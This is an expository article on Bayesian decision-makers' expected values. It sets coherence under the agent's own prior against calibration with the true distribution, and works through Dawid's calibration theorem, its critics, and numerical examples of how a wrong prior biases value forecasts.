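# A Bayesian agent's expected values: coherent by its own prior, calibrated against the world?

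## What are the inside view and the outside view of an agent's expected values?

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker, such as a person, firm or computer program, that holds its uncertainty as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. Before it acts, it calculates each option's expected value, which is how much the option is worth on average over the outcomes the agent considers possible. Expected values are also forecasts, since the outcome can turn out higher or lower. These forecasts are right on average according to the agent's own probabilities, but they can be persistently too high or too low given how often things really happen, even if the agent's reasoning is flawless.

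### Prior, evidence and expected value

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees the evidence in question. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) sets out the standard decision problem. The agent cannot see the state of the world, but it sees an observation that depends on the state, and it chooses an action. The utility is a number for how well that action turns out in that state. The prior contains a probability for each state and, for each state, a probability for each thing the agent might observe.

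The agent conditions on an observation by discarding every possibility that conflicts with it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again add to one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a state is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observation in that state. To find an action's expected value, the agent multiplies the action's utility in each state by the state's new probability and adds up the results.

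Suppose a project is worth 10 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the agent's prior probability that it is good is 0.5. In a test, 80% of good projects pass and 20% of bad ones do. If the project passes, multiplying each prior probability by the matching pass rate gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "good" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "bad". Scaled to add to one, these become 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If the project fails, the two probabilities swap and the expected value is 2. These expected values, 8 and 2, are the agent's value forecasts.

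This arithmetic did not require the agent to start from 0.5. The theory requires only coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability, including updating by conditioning. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid follows an older tradition and explains coherence through bets. Let A be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that gives the event probability p regards a bet that returns c × (A − p) as fair. The stake c is small and can be positive or negative, so the agent will take either side. Its probabilities are coherent if no combination of such bets is certain to lose. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent. With a stake of 1 on each, the return is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 whatever the weather, because exactly one of the two events happens. Ruling out such losses gives the addition law of probability. A similar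 argument, using bets that are cancelled if some condition fails, gives the multiplication law, and with it the formula for conditional probabilities.

### Calibration, for events and for values

One can check coherence without knowing any outcomes, but checking calibration requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% probability of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Real forecasting systems are often miscalibrated. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin's public schools that uses eighth-grade tests to predict how likely each student is to graduate on time. Among students with the same predicted probability, the share who graduated on time differed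 from that probability.

For values, the average takes the place of the share. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the cases that the agent forecast at v, the average realized value is v. Write U for the realized value and V for the forecast; then the condition is

E_D[U | V = v] = v, for every v that the agent ever forecasts.

The event version is a special case, because a share is the average of ones and zeros. D is the distribution that the cases come from, and Derr and colleagues always define a predictor as calibrated *on* some D. Without D, the claim that a forecaster is calibrated has no definite meaning, because the same forecasts can satisfy the equation on one distribution and badly violate it on another.

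Bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome over all cases. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, distinguish this overall comparison from auto-calibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes at each forecast value. Calibrated forecasts have no bias, but miscalibrated forecasts can also have none if their errors cancel. Suppose that half of all real projects are good, as the agent assumed, but that the test is right only 60% of the time instead of 80%. Projects forecast at 8 then turn out to be worth 6 on average, and projects forecast at 2 turn out to be worth 4, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 5. A prior can therefore be wrong about the reliability of the evidence even when it is right about the base rate. Calibration also differs from accuracy, since an agent that gave every project the same average value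 could be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

### The same forecasts under two distributions

If the agent applies the test that is right 80% of the time to 1,000 projects, its prior leads it to expect 500 good projects, worth 10 each, and 500 bad ones, worth 0. It expects 400 of the good projects and 100 of the bad ones to pass, so the 500 that pass are worth 8 on average. The 500 that fail include 100 good projects, so they are worth 2 on average. These averages match the agent's forecasts for the two groups. Across all 1,000 projects, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 5, so from the agent's point of view its forecasts need no correction.

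Now suppose only 20% of real projects are good and the test is as reliable as before. Of 1,000 projects, 200 are good, and 160 of those pass. The other 800 are bad, and 20% of them, another 160, pass. So a project that passes is as likely to be bad as good.

| Distribution | Test result | Good projects | Bad projects | Agent's forecast | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's prior | pass | 400 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
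| Agent's prior | fail | 100 | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Real projects | pass | 160 | 160 | 8 | 5 |
| Real projects | fail | 40 | 640 | 2 | 0.59 |

The agent still forecasts 8 and 2, because its prior has not changed. The projects forecast at 8 bring 5 on average, and those forecast at 2 bring about 0.59. Over all 1,000 projects, the average forecast is (320 × 8 + 680 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.92 and the average outcome is 2, so the bias is 1.92, nearly as large as the average outcome itself. Half of the bias comes from the projects forecast at 2, because there are more than twice as many of them, though the error on each is smaller.

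A pass raises the share of good projects from 20% to 50%, but the agent believes it raises the share from 50% to 80%. The error comes entirely from the agent's prior, since the test is as accurate as the agent thinks and the agent updates correctly. Simeone notes that in Bayesian decision-making, the expected utility an agent computes is a reliable estimate of its performance on the assumption that its model and prior are valid. An agent with calibrated forecasts can plan on its own expected values, but the agent in the example can't. If it takes on all 320 projects that passed and budgets for 8 from each, it expects 2,560 and receives 1,600.

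### Three standpoints

Averaging "forecast minus outcome" requires a distribution, and there are three candidates. The first is the agent's prior, P. The second is the true distribution, T, which is how often situations of the given kind really occur (the 20% in the example). The third is an outside observer's prior, Q.

An observer's probabilities, Q, can differ from the true ones, T. The two are easy to confuse because an observer who criticizes the agent usually believes that his own probabilities are close to the truth. Suppose one observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a project is good, another starts with 0.7, and both consider the test as reliable as the agent does. The first expects the agent's forecasts to average 4.28 and the projects to average 3, so he thinks the agent is too optimistic by 1.28. The second expects averages of 5.72 and 7, so he thinks the agent is too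 pessimistic by the same amount. Both observers, like the agent, have reasoned correctly from their own priors. If the real share of good projects is 20%, the first observer is right that the agent is too optimistic but underestimates by how much.

The inside view assesses an agent's forecasts using the agent's own prior, P. An outside view assesses them using some other prior or realized outcomes. Outcomes are stronger evidence than another prior because they are facts rather than opinions, though a short run of outcomes can also mislead.

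In psychology, the inside view and the outside view are two ways of making a forecast. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the inside view as forecasting from the plan and details of the case at hand, and the outside view as forecasting from the record of similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls a team that expected to finish a textbook in about two years until a colleague remembered that comparable teams had taken seven to ten years or had given up. For a Bayesian agent, the terms instead refer to whose probabilities, or which outcomes, are used to assess a forecast already made. An agent that has built the record of similar cases into its prior therefore still takes the inside view when it judges its forecasts by that prior.

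### When there is no true distribution

P exists whenever there is a Bayesian agent, and Q whenever there is a Bayesian observer, but T also needs a population of cases. The 20% in the example is a proportion that somebody could in principle find by listing the projects and counting the good ones. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) calls such a proportion an enumerative probability, and calls its idealized extension to endless trials under identical conditions, such as endless tosses of a coin, a frequency probability. Both are properties of groups of cases.

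Agents assign probabilities to many things that happen only once. Dawid's example is a statistical model of the weather that includes a number for the correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. That noon gives only one pair of temperatures, and a correlation can't be measured from one pair. Dawid finds taking the correlation over imagined reruns of the Earth's whole weather history closer to science fiction than to science, because we can observe only "the single universe we in fact inhabit". A forecast about a one-off event can still turn out badly wrong, but it makes little sense to call it miscalibrated on its own, because there is no frequency to compare it with.

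A one-off forecast may have no T of its own, but an agent's one-off forecasts can together make up a population to which T applies, even if the events are quite unlike each other. In his earlier article, Dawid points out that calibration needs only a set of forecasts and their outcomes, not repeated trials under constant conditions or a "true" probability of rain for a particular day. How much that population has to do with the *next* one-off forecast is a harder question.

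The same difficulty arises in a milder form even when there are many similar cases. Suppose that 20% of all projects are good but that 40% of those from one particular laboratory are. The average worth of projects that pass the test is then 5 among all projects and about 7.3 among the laboratory's. The agent's forecast of 8 for a project from that laboratory is too high by 3 relative to all projects that pass, but by only about 0.7 relative to the laboratory's. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses it to challenge the common reading of risk scores, which holds that if a score is calibrated within a group, it gives the probability for each member. That step from the group to the individual needs an argument, and the paper finds that defenders of this reading have offered none. So a statement about T should specify the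 class of cases it covers.

Some subjectivists would go further and deny that T is a probability at all. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, reads this as rejecting only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. On that view, the 20% is a fact about a list of projects, and the probability that the next project is good is still someone's degree of belief. Calibration seems unaffected, because it uses only the frequency.

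### How little coherence demands

In the project example, the agent's prior was wrong but not silly. A silly prior can also be coherent, as Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in a published comment on Dawid's 1982 article. He imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

This forecaster is coherent, because coherence requires only that no combination of bets is certain to lose. The forecaster's p is 1 for rain on odd days and 0 for rain on even days, so if it rains on exactly the odd days, A equals p every time and every bet returns zero. Kadane called coherence "a very mild set of constraints" and added that, given his own beliefs about the weather, he expected that it would not be many days before something happened to which such a person had given probability zero.

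Kadane was judging the forecaster by Q. The forecaster does just as badly under T if it really rains on 30% of odd days, when the forecast is 100%, and on 30% of even days, when the forecast is 0%. Conditioning can't correct these forecasts, because on the first dry odd day Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. By the forecaster's own prior, though, there will be no dry odd days and the record will be perfect forever. Dawid proved that every coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way is just as sure of being well calibrated in the long run.

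## Why does a coherent agent always expect its own forecasts to be right?

Kadane's forecaster has strange beliefs about the weather, but his confidence in his own record is normal, because every Bayesian agent expects its forecasts to be right on average. The proof for a single forecast takes two lines.

### A single forecast

Write X for the evidence, U for the realized value and V for the forecast, as before. The agent makes its forecast by averaging U under its prior, given the evidence:

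V = E_P[U | X].

Once the agent has seen X, V is a fixed number, so the error it expects is

E_P[U − V | X] = E_P[U | X] − V = 0.

The agent's expected error is zero given any evidence it might see, so it is also zero on average over any collection of possible evidence. Averaging over all possible evidence gives E_P[U − V] = 0, which means no bias. Averaging only over the evidence that leads to a forecast of v gives E_P[U | V = v] = v, which is calibration. Both results follow from the law of iterated expectations, under which averaging within groups and then averaging those results, weighted by each group's probability, gives the same answer as averaging everything at once.

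P enters this argument twice. The agent uses it to make the forecast and then uses it again to grade the forecast. If someone grades with the true distribution instead, the second line becomes

E_T[U − V | X] = E_T[U | X] − E_P[U | X],

and nothing forces the two terms to be equal. For the projects that passed the test in the earlier example, the difference is 5 − 8 = −3. It would be zero if P and T agreed on what projects with a given test result are worth on average, even if they disagreed about how many projects pass.

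So the result is close to a tautology, since the agent is comparing an average with itself. But it still rules out an agent expecting its own forecast to be too high by 1, because the agent would already have lowered the forecast by 1.

### A long record, with feedback

An expected error of zero on each forecast guarantees little about a long record. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 machines from one factory and thinks it equally likely that they all work or that none do, so he gives each machine a 50% chance of working. Each forecast has an expected error of zero, yet he is sure that his record will be off by 50 percentage points, because either 0% or 100% of the machines will work. If he instead tries the machines one at a time and updates as he goes, his forecasts jump to 0% or 100% after the first machine, and he expects no further errors.

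Dawid's 1982 theorem is about a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain tomorrow, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. The weather on one day may depend in any way on the weather on other days, and he may use any other evidence he likes.

To check him, someone picks out a test set of days. The checker can decide about each day as late as the evening before, using anything the forecaster knows by then, including the forecast itself. Let s_n be the share of the first n test days on which it rains and f_n the average forecast for those days. The theorem is that, if the test set never runs out,

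s_n − f_n → 0 with P-probability one.

The forecaster's prior gives probability one to the gap closing. If the test days are those with a forecast very near 30%, this is ordinary calibration. But the checker could also choose Sundays, days after rain, or days on which a rival forecaster disagrees, and the forecaster is certain of passing those tests too.

The checker must choose each day before seeing its outcome. Otherwise he could pick only dry days, and the share of rainy days would be zero whatever the forecasts had been. A firm that reviews only its failed projects makes the same mistake. In the earlier example, the agent expects 100 of its 500 passing projects to be bad. A review of only the bad ones would find every forecast too high by 8, even if the agent's prior matched the world exactly.

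### How the proof works

The proof shows that the sum of the forecaster's errors, taken with shrinking weights, converges. The error on the nth test day, e_n, is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast.

1. Given everything the forecaster knows the evening before, the expected value of e_n is zero. This is the result for a single forecast. Choosing the day for the test set doesn't disturb it, because he already knows about the choice when he makes that calculation.
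2. Now form the weighted total M_n = e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3 + … + e_n/n. Each new term has an expected value of zero given the past, so M_n is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example.
3. The errors are uncorrelated, because the forecaster knows the earlier ones by the time he expects zero for the next. Their variances therefore add. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, so the variance of M_n is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.645, which keeps the variance below 0.42 however long the record becomes.
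4. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale whose variance stays under a fixed bound approaches a finite limit with probability one.
5. By Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sums, whenever e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3 + … approaches a finite limit, the plain average (e_1 + … + e_n)/n goes to zero. That average is s_n − f_n.

Every expected value, variance and probability in these steps is the forecaster's own, under P.

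The third step also gives a bound for finite records. Since the errors are uncorrelated, the average of n of them has a variance of at most 1/(4n). By the forecaster's own prior, the gap between his average forecast and the share of rainy days over 10,000 test days has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

### From rain to values

Dawid extends the theorem from events to quantities of any kind, as long as the forecaster's variance for the next outcome always stays below some fixed number. Many value forecasts meet this condition. For example, a project forecast at 8 is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 16, and a project forecast at 2 has the same variance. An agent that learns how each project turns out is therefore certain that, in the long run, the projects it forecasts at 8 will be worth 8 on average.

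Dawid expected a weaker condition on the variance to be enough, but some condition is needed. Suppose an agent is offered a series of lottery tickets in which ticket n pays 2^n with probability 1/2^n. The agent values every ticket at 1, which is the right expected value. The chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Because this sum is finite, only finitely many tickets ever win, with probability one. So the agent is sure that its average return will fall towards 0 while its average forecast stays at 1. The expected error on each ticket is still zero, because the prize doubles each time the chance of winning halves. An agent whose expected values depend on tiny chances of huge payoffs may therefore foresee that its forecasts will look too optimistic, yet have no reason to lower any of them.

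### Pratt's medians

Dawid built on an unpublished 1962 paper by John Pratt of Harvard's business school. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a median for the next day's maximum temperature, a figure he thinks the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. After many days, he finds that 80% of the temperatures were above his medians.

By definition, he gave each temperature a probability of 1/2 of exceeding its median. He did so knowing all the earlier results, so by his own probabilities the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 6 in 10 billion, and the chance that the long-run share of heads is 80% is zero.

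The forecaster may have raised his medians a good deal by conditioning on the warm days. But whatever median he arrives at tonight, he gives tomorrow's temperature exactly a 50% chance of exceeding it. The long run of temperatures above his earlier medians doesn't change that, because he has already taken it into account. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback must completely discount the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

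### Does this certainty count against coherence?

A coherent forecaster has to give probability zero to being miscalibrated. Dawid thought this conflicted with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called "Cromwell's rule", the requirement that no possible event should have probability zero. Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule needs exceptions, because a dart has to land somewhere on the board even though the probability that it hits any exact point is zero. Dawid therefore restricted the rule to events that one can't reasonably ignore. He argued that miscalibration is such an event, since forecasts are rarely well calibrated in practice and "no realistic forecaster would believe too strongly in his own calibration performance". He wrote that the conflict had shaken his confidence in the universal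 applicability of the theory of coherence.

The evidence on real forecasters is more mixed than that argument suggests. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated, but he also cites studies that found poor calibration. His argument requires only that miscalibration is a realistic possibility.

Dawid's remedy was to treat one's own prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and change or drop when its predictions conflict with what happens. He admitted that a forecaster who treats his prior this way is being incoherent, and that nothing guarantees he will do better as a result. He still held to the general idea. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, combined personal probabilities with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific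 theories must be open to refutation. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, he described himself to Vovk and Shafer (2023) as a very untypical Bayesian and said he wanted a criterion by which "you're in trouble" if something you gave probability one doesn't happen.

Kadane accepted the theorem but did not share the alarm about it. He took it to express the belief that, in the infinitely far future, he will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain, "down to an irreducible stochastic nub", which he did not find unreasonable. He also pointed out that to write down a full prior, he would have to list everything he might ever observe, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet, and decide now how each would change his forecasts. No human being could do this. But someone who had done it would already have decided how to respond to a run of bad forecasts,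 so the run would give him no reason to change anything else. Besides, no finite run settles what happens in the limit.

Dawid partly answered that last point. He wrote that, in practice, one should choose in advance a pattern of poor calibration that has a probability near zero over a long but finite record, and doubt the prior if that pattern appears. *The calibration question* adds that a forecaster may attribute a particular bad experience to luck, but must weigh this against the chance that his knowledge was inadequate. Luck is a poor explanation when 80 of 100 temperatures are above the median.

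Kadane seems right about the ideal agent and Dawid about people. A person who says "30%" hasn't derived the figure from a complete prior, so he can sensibly doubt whether his forecasts match those such a prior would give. He can therefore doubt his calibration without contradicting the theorem. An agent that computes its forecasts from an explicit prior has no such reason for doubt. Its designers can question the prior, but the agent will still assign probability zero to long-run miscalibration.

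### Sequences that defeat every forecaster

Dawid had wondered whether some special prior might be calibrated whatever happened, which would have removed the conflict. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is no such prior. For any forecaster, one can construct weather in which it snows on every day he gives snow a probability below 50% and on no other day, so his forecasts are miscalibrated.

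The sequence that defeats a forecaster can be simple. Suppose he treats snow as the toss of a coin with unknown bias and starts with every bias equally likely. His forecast is then always (snowy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). Suppose also that it snows whenever his forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. His forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on, and the weather alternates forever between dry and snowy days, starting with a dry one. His forecasts approach 50% and it snows on half of all days, so he looks well calibrated on a rough check. But every day he gives exactly a 50% chance of snow is dry, while it snows every time he gives a slightly lower chance.

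In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster has uncountably many such sequences, too many to put in even an endless list. He also showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which every forecasting method that a computer could carry out fails. Dawid replied that the sequences in this second group must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole group probability zero. An uncountable set can have probability zero. With a fair coin, for example, uncountably many infinite sequences have heads on every second toss, but the probability of getting one of them is zero.

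In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the philosopher Belot measured the size of a set of sequences in another way, borrowed from topology. It uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence forever, each adding as many days as they like. The first player tries to make the resulting sequence lie in the set, and the second tries to keep it out. If the second player can always win, topologists regard the set as negligible, or "meagre", and call the sequences outside it typical.

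Suppose the set consists of the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated. On each of her turns, the second player adds a snowy day when the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the others exceeds 25 percentage points. Even if the first player spends a million days repairing the record, the second player can spend long enough ruining it again. The two averages therefore never both settle at zero, and the second player wins. This means that every forecaster fails on typical sequences. All computable forecasters even fail at once on a typical sequence, because there are few enough of them to list. Belot concluded that if rationality requires coherence, it requires us to be certain of success at a task even though we know that success is rare among the possibilities. He added that this is no special problem for a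 practical statistician, who has little use for calibration in the limit.

Much depends here on what "rare" means. Belot (2013) made a parallel argument about whether Bayesians converge to the truth. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues replied that, for a fair coin, the sequences in which the share of heads approaches 50% are also meagre. In sequences that are typical in this sense, the running share of heads swings forever between values near 0% and values near 100%. The same game shows why, because the second player can always add enough heads to push the share above 99%, and then enough tails to pull it below 1%. It would be stranger for an agent to give every meagre set probability zero than to be confident in its own calibration, because the agent would then have to be certain, before seeing any data, that all frequencies behave like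 this, and no evidence would ever change its mind.

The reply seems decisive against using topology to judge how likely failure is. The second player is an opponent who reads every forecast and can wait indefinitely, and weather doesn't behave that way. But Oakes had already proved that calibration depends on which sequence actually comes up, and that result still holds. The agent's certainty therefore reflects what its prior assumes about the world.

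### Certain of being miscalibrated

The theorem's one exception is for agents who reject countable additivity, which its proof assumes. Countable additivity means that when no two events on an infinite list can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The betting argument for coherence uses only finitely many bets at a time, so it doesn't require this assumption, and de Finetti didn't insist on it. Elga (2016) argues in *Bayesian Humility* that Bayesians who reject it are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

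Cisewski and colleagues describe an agent of this kind, which believes that a coin is fair for now but will at some point change permanently, coming up heads either 10% or 90% of the time. The agent is certain that the change will come, yet gives probability zero to its coming at any particular toss. It therefore forecasts heads at 50% on every toss, whatever it has seen. The agent is coherent in de Finetti's sense, but it is certain of being miscalibrated because it is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 10% or 90%. Cisewski and colleagues consider such an agent unreasonable because it could never learn anything from the tosses about when the change will come. Gong and colleagues likewise argue that some proposed "modest" probabilities of this type are deceptive, because they can lead an agent towards certainty in a false hypothesis.

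Dawid believed that his general conclusion, suitably interpreted, would hold without countable additivity. He was right for finite records. The bound of 1/(4n) on the variance does not require infinite sequences, and it applies to this agent too. The agent is all but certain that close to half of the next 10,000 tosses, or the next billion, will be heads, as it forecasts.

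## How far off can the forecasts be when the world does not follow the agent's prior?

The forecast error depends on how wrong the prior is and how heavily the agent relies on it. Both effects are easiest to see when values and measurement errors follow bell curves, because two short formulas then describe the whole error.

### The normal model

An option has an unknown value U. The agent sees a signal X, which is U plus random noise. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of σ. The agent's prior for U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m_P and standard deviation s_P. Bayes' rule then makes the forecast a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean:

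V = w_P X + (1 − w_P) m_P, where w_P = s_P²/(s_P² + σ²).

If the signal is precise or the prior is vague, w_P is close to 1 and the forecast follows the signal. As the signal gets noisier or the prior narrower, w_P falls towards 0 and the forecast moves towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

Now suppose that the values of real options have mean m_T and standard deviation s_T. The signals are right on average, so they average m_T, and the forecasts average w_P m_T + (1 − w_P) m_P. Subtracting m_T gives the average error:

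E_T[V − U] = (1 − w_P)(m_P − m_T).

An agent that gives the signal a weight of 0.9 therefore passes on only a tenth of the error in its prior mean. The true spread s_T has no effect on the average error, but it does affect calibration. Someone who knew T would give the signal a weight of w_T = s_T²/(s_T² + σ²) and expect the option to be worth w_T X + (1 − w_T) m_T. One can work out X from the agent's forecast, and substituting it gives

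E_T[U | V = v] = m_T + (w_T/w_P)(v − v̄),

where v̄ is the agent's average forecast. This is the calibration line. For a calibrated agent it is simply E_T[U | V = v] = v, with a slope of 1. If the slope w_T/w_P is below 1, the agent's forecasts are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too cautious.

The table applies the formulas to four agents, all with σ = 1.

| Agent's prior (mean, s.d.) | True distribution (mean, s.d.) | Average error | Slope | Average value after a forecast of 2 |
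|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The first agent expects values to vary twice as much as they do. It gives the signal a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 would be right, so it turns a signal of 2.5 into a forecast of 2, and such options are worth 1.25 on average. Its forecasts of −2 are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel. The agent is more accurate than it expects, with a mean squared error of 0.68 instead of the 0.8 its prior implies, because the real values are less spread out. Someone who knew T would achieve 0.5.

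The third agent's prior has the right spread but the wrong mean. The agent weights the signal correctly, but its forecasts are 0.5 too high on average, whether it forecasts 2 or −2. The fourth agent's prior gets both the spread and the mean wrong. Its average error is smaller than the third agent's because its vaguer prior has less influence on its forecasts.

Overconfidence in the evidence can have the same effect as an overly wide prior. The weight depends only on the ratio of s_P to σ, so an agent that has the correct prior spread of 1 but believes the noise is 0.5 instead of 1 also uses a weight of 0.8. If its prior mean is 0, it makes the same forecasts as the first agent.

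### What a choice of spread commits the agent to

Stephen Senn's *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* shows how much someone claims by choosing the spread of a prior. In his example, a researcher studying whether a new rheumatism drug affects blood pressure picks a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 4 mmHg. The variance between patients is about 120, so the average of eight patients has a variance of about 15, slightly less than the prior's 16. The data therefore count for more than the prior from the eighth patient on.

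If the researcher regards the new drug's effect as a random draw from the effects of all such drugs, the prior also specifies the exact distribution of those effects. It implies, for example, that about 5% of the drugs change blood pressure by more than 8 mmHg. Senn calls such a prior "100% informative about itself", because the researcher cannot learn from the data that the spread is wrong. If the real standard deviation is 2, the slope of the calibration line after eight patients is about 0.41, so when the researcher forecasts a rise of 4 mmHg, the real rise is about 1.6 mmHg on average.

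Researchers can sometimes estimate the real spread of effects. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) uses many clinical trials to estimate how true effects are distributed relative to the trials' noise. Companies can do the same with A/B tests, in which they show a changed product to randomly chosen users. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) notes that any informative prior shrinks the estimates, and that calibration comes from fitting the prior to the real effects in a company's experiments.

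Even a fitted prior can produce badly wrong forecasts for unusual cases, because in the normal model the error grows with the signal. The first agent in the table overestimates by 0.75 after a signal of 2.5 and by 3 after a signal of 10. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this at Meta by loosening the prior for experiments with extreme results. If the noise and the fitted spread are both 1, the ordinary formula estimates an effect of 5 from a result of 10, while theirs estimates about 9.6. If effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, 5 is right and their estimate is nearly double the right value. But a result of 10 would then be about seven standard deviations from the mean and would almost never occur, so seeing one is good reason to doubt the curve.

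### One true value or a whole population?

An agent with exactly the right prior still makes forecasts that are biased in one sense. Suppose the mean is 0 and all the spreads are 1, so that w_P = 0.5. Options truly worth 2 produce signals that average 2 and forecasts that average 1, so the agent undervalues them by 1 on average. Yet the options it forecasts at 1 are worth 1 on average. All of these had a signal of 2, and among them, options worth 2 with accurate signals are as common as options worth 0 with signals that were 2 too high.

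For options with a fixed true value u, the average error is (1 − w_P)(m_P − u), so an informative prior biases the forecasts at every u except the prior mean. Averaged over the whole population, the error is (1 − w_P)(m_P − m_T), as before, which in this model is nonzero only when the prior mean is wrong.

The fixed-value bias is not limited to bell curves. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, show that a Bayesian forecast can be unbiased at every true value only if the agent expects it to be exactly right every time. Suppose V is such a forecast of the true value U, and take all averages under the agent's prior. Since V is the expected value of U given the evidence, the average of U × V equals the average of V². Since V is unbiased at each value of U, the average of U × V also equals the average of U². The mean squared error, which is the average of U²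 − 2UV + V², is therefore zero.

Removing this bias can be a strange goal for a forecast. Suppose mothers and their adult daughters have the same average height and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.5. Women who are 8 cm above average have daughters who average 4 cm above, so 4 cm is the sensible prediction. But daughters who are themselves 8 cm above average have mothers who average only 4 cm above, so the predictions for these daughters average just 2 cm above. Removing the bias at every daughter's height would require doubling the mother's difference from the average instead of halving it. The prediction for the daughter of a woman 8 cm above average would then be 16 cm above average.

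Much of the disagreement between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians is about which of these averages matters. Frequentists treat probability as long-run frequency. They traditionally hold the true value fixed, imagine repeating the measurement, and want the errors to average to zero whatever that value is. The raw signal X meets this requirement regardless of the agent's prior. Bayesians hold the measurement fixed and average over the values that might have produced it. In *Unbiasedness*, the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) objects that pursuing unbiasedness can lead to extreme, implausible claims that the data don't support. He adds that supposedly unbiased methods are biased once you account for which analyses researchers choose to perform and report.

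In the normal model, the Bayesian agent's forecasts are more accurate than the raw signal unless its prior is quite wrong. The raw signal is right on average, but the slope of its calibration line is w_T, which is always below 1, so high signals tend to be too high and low ones too low. If all the standard deviations are 1 and the agent's prior mean is off by d, the agent's mean squared error is 0.5 + d²/4, compared with 1 for the raw signal. The agent is then more accurate as long as its prior mean is off by less than about 1.4 standard deviations.

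### A bound for any prior

Even when the distributions are not bell curves, one can bound the error by measuring how far apart P and T are. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when P and T are identical, to 1, when some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other.

Consider a fixed plan that is worth between 0 and H however things turn out. The plan may contain instructions such as "invest if the test is positive", but they must not depend on whose probabilities are right. Then

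|E_P[U] − E_T[U]| ≤ H × TV.

The bound holds because the plan's expected value is the area under a curve that gives, for each t from 0 to H, the probability that the plan is worth more than t. At each t, the curves for P and T differ by at most TV, so over a width of H the areas differ by at most H × TV. The bound can't be improved in general. In the example of projects worth 10 or 0, the agent thought 50% were good when 20% were, so the bound is 10 × 0.3 = 3. An agent that takes on every project expects 5 from each and gets 2 on average, a gap equal to the bound.

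The bound is useful only if H is not too large. With a prize of 10 million, even a disagreement of one in a million changes the expected value by 10.

### Forecasts after a rare observation

The bound applies to a plan the agent evaluates in advance. Once the agent has seen evidence, its forecast can be off by much more. Suppose a mining company looks for ore at sites worth 10 if they contain it and 0 if they don't. The company thinks 1% of sites contain ore, but only 0.1% do. Its survey flags every site with ore and also 1% of the barren ones.

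Before any survey, the company values a site at 0.1, but sites are worth 0.01 on average, so the error is 0.09. After the survey flags a site, the company calculates the probability of ore as 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50%, and values the site at 5. Only about 9% of flagged sites contain ore, so they are worth 0.9 on average. The error is now 4.1, about 46 times as large, although the survey works exactly as the company thinks.

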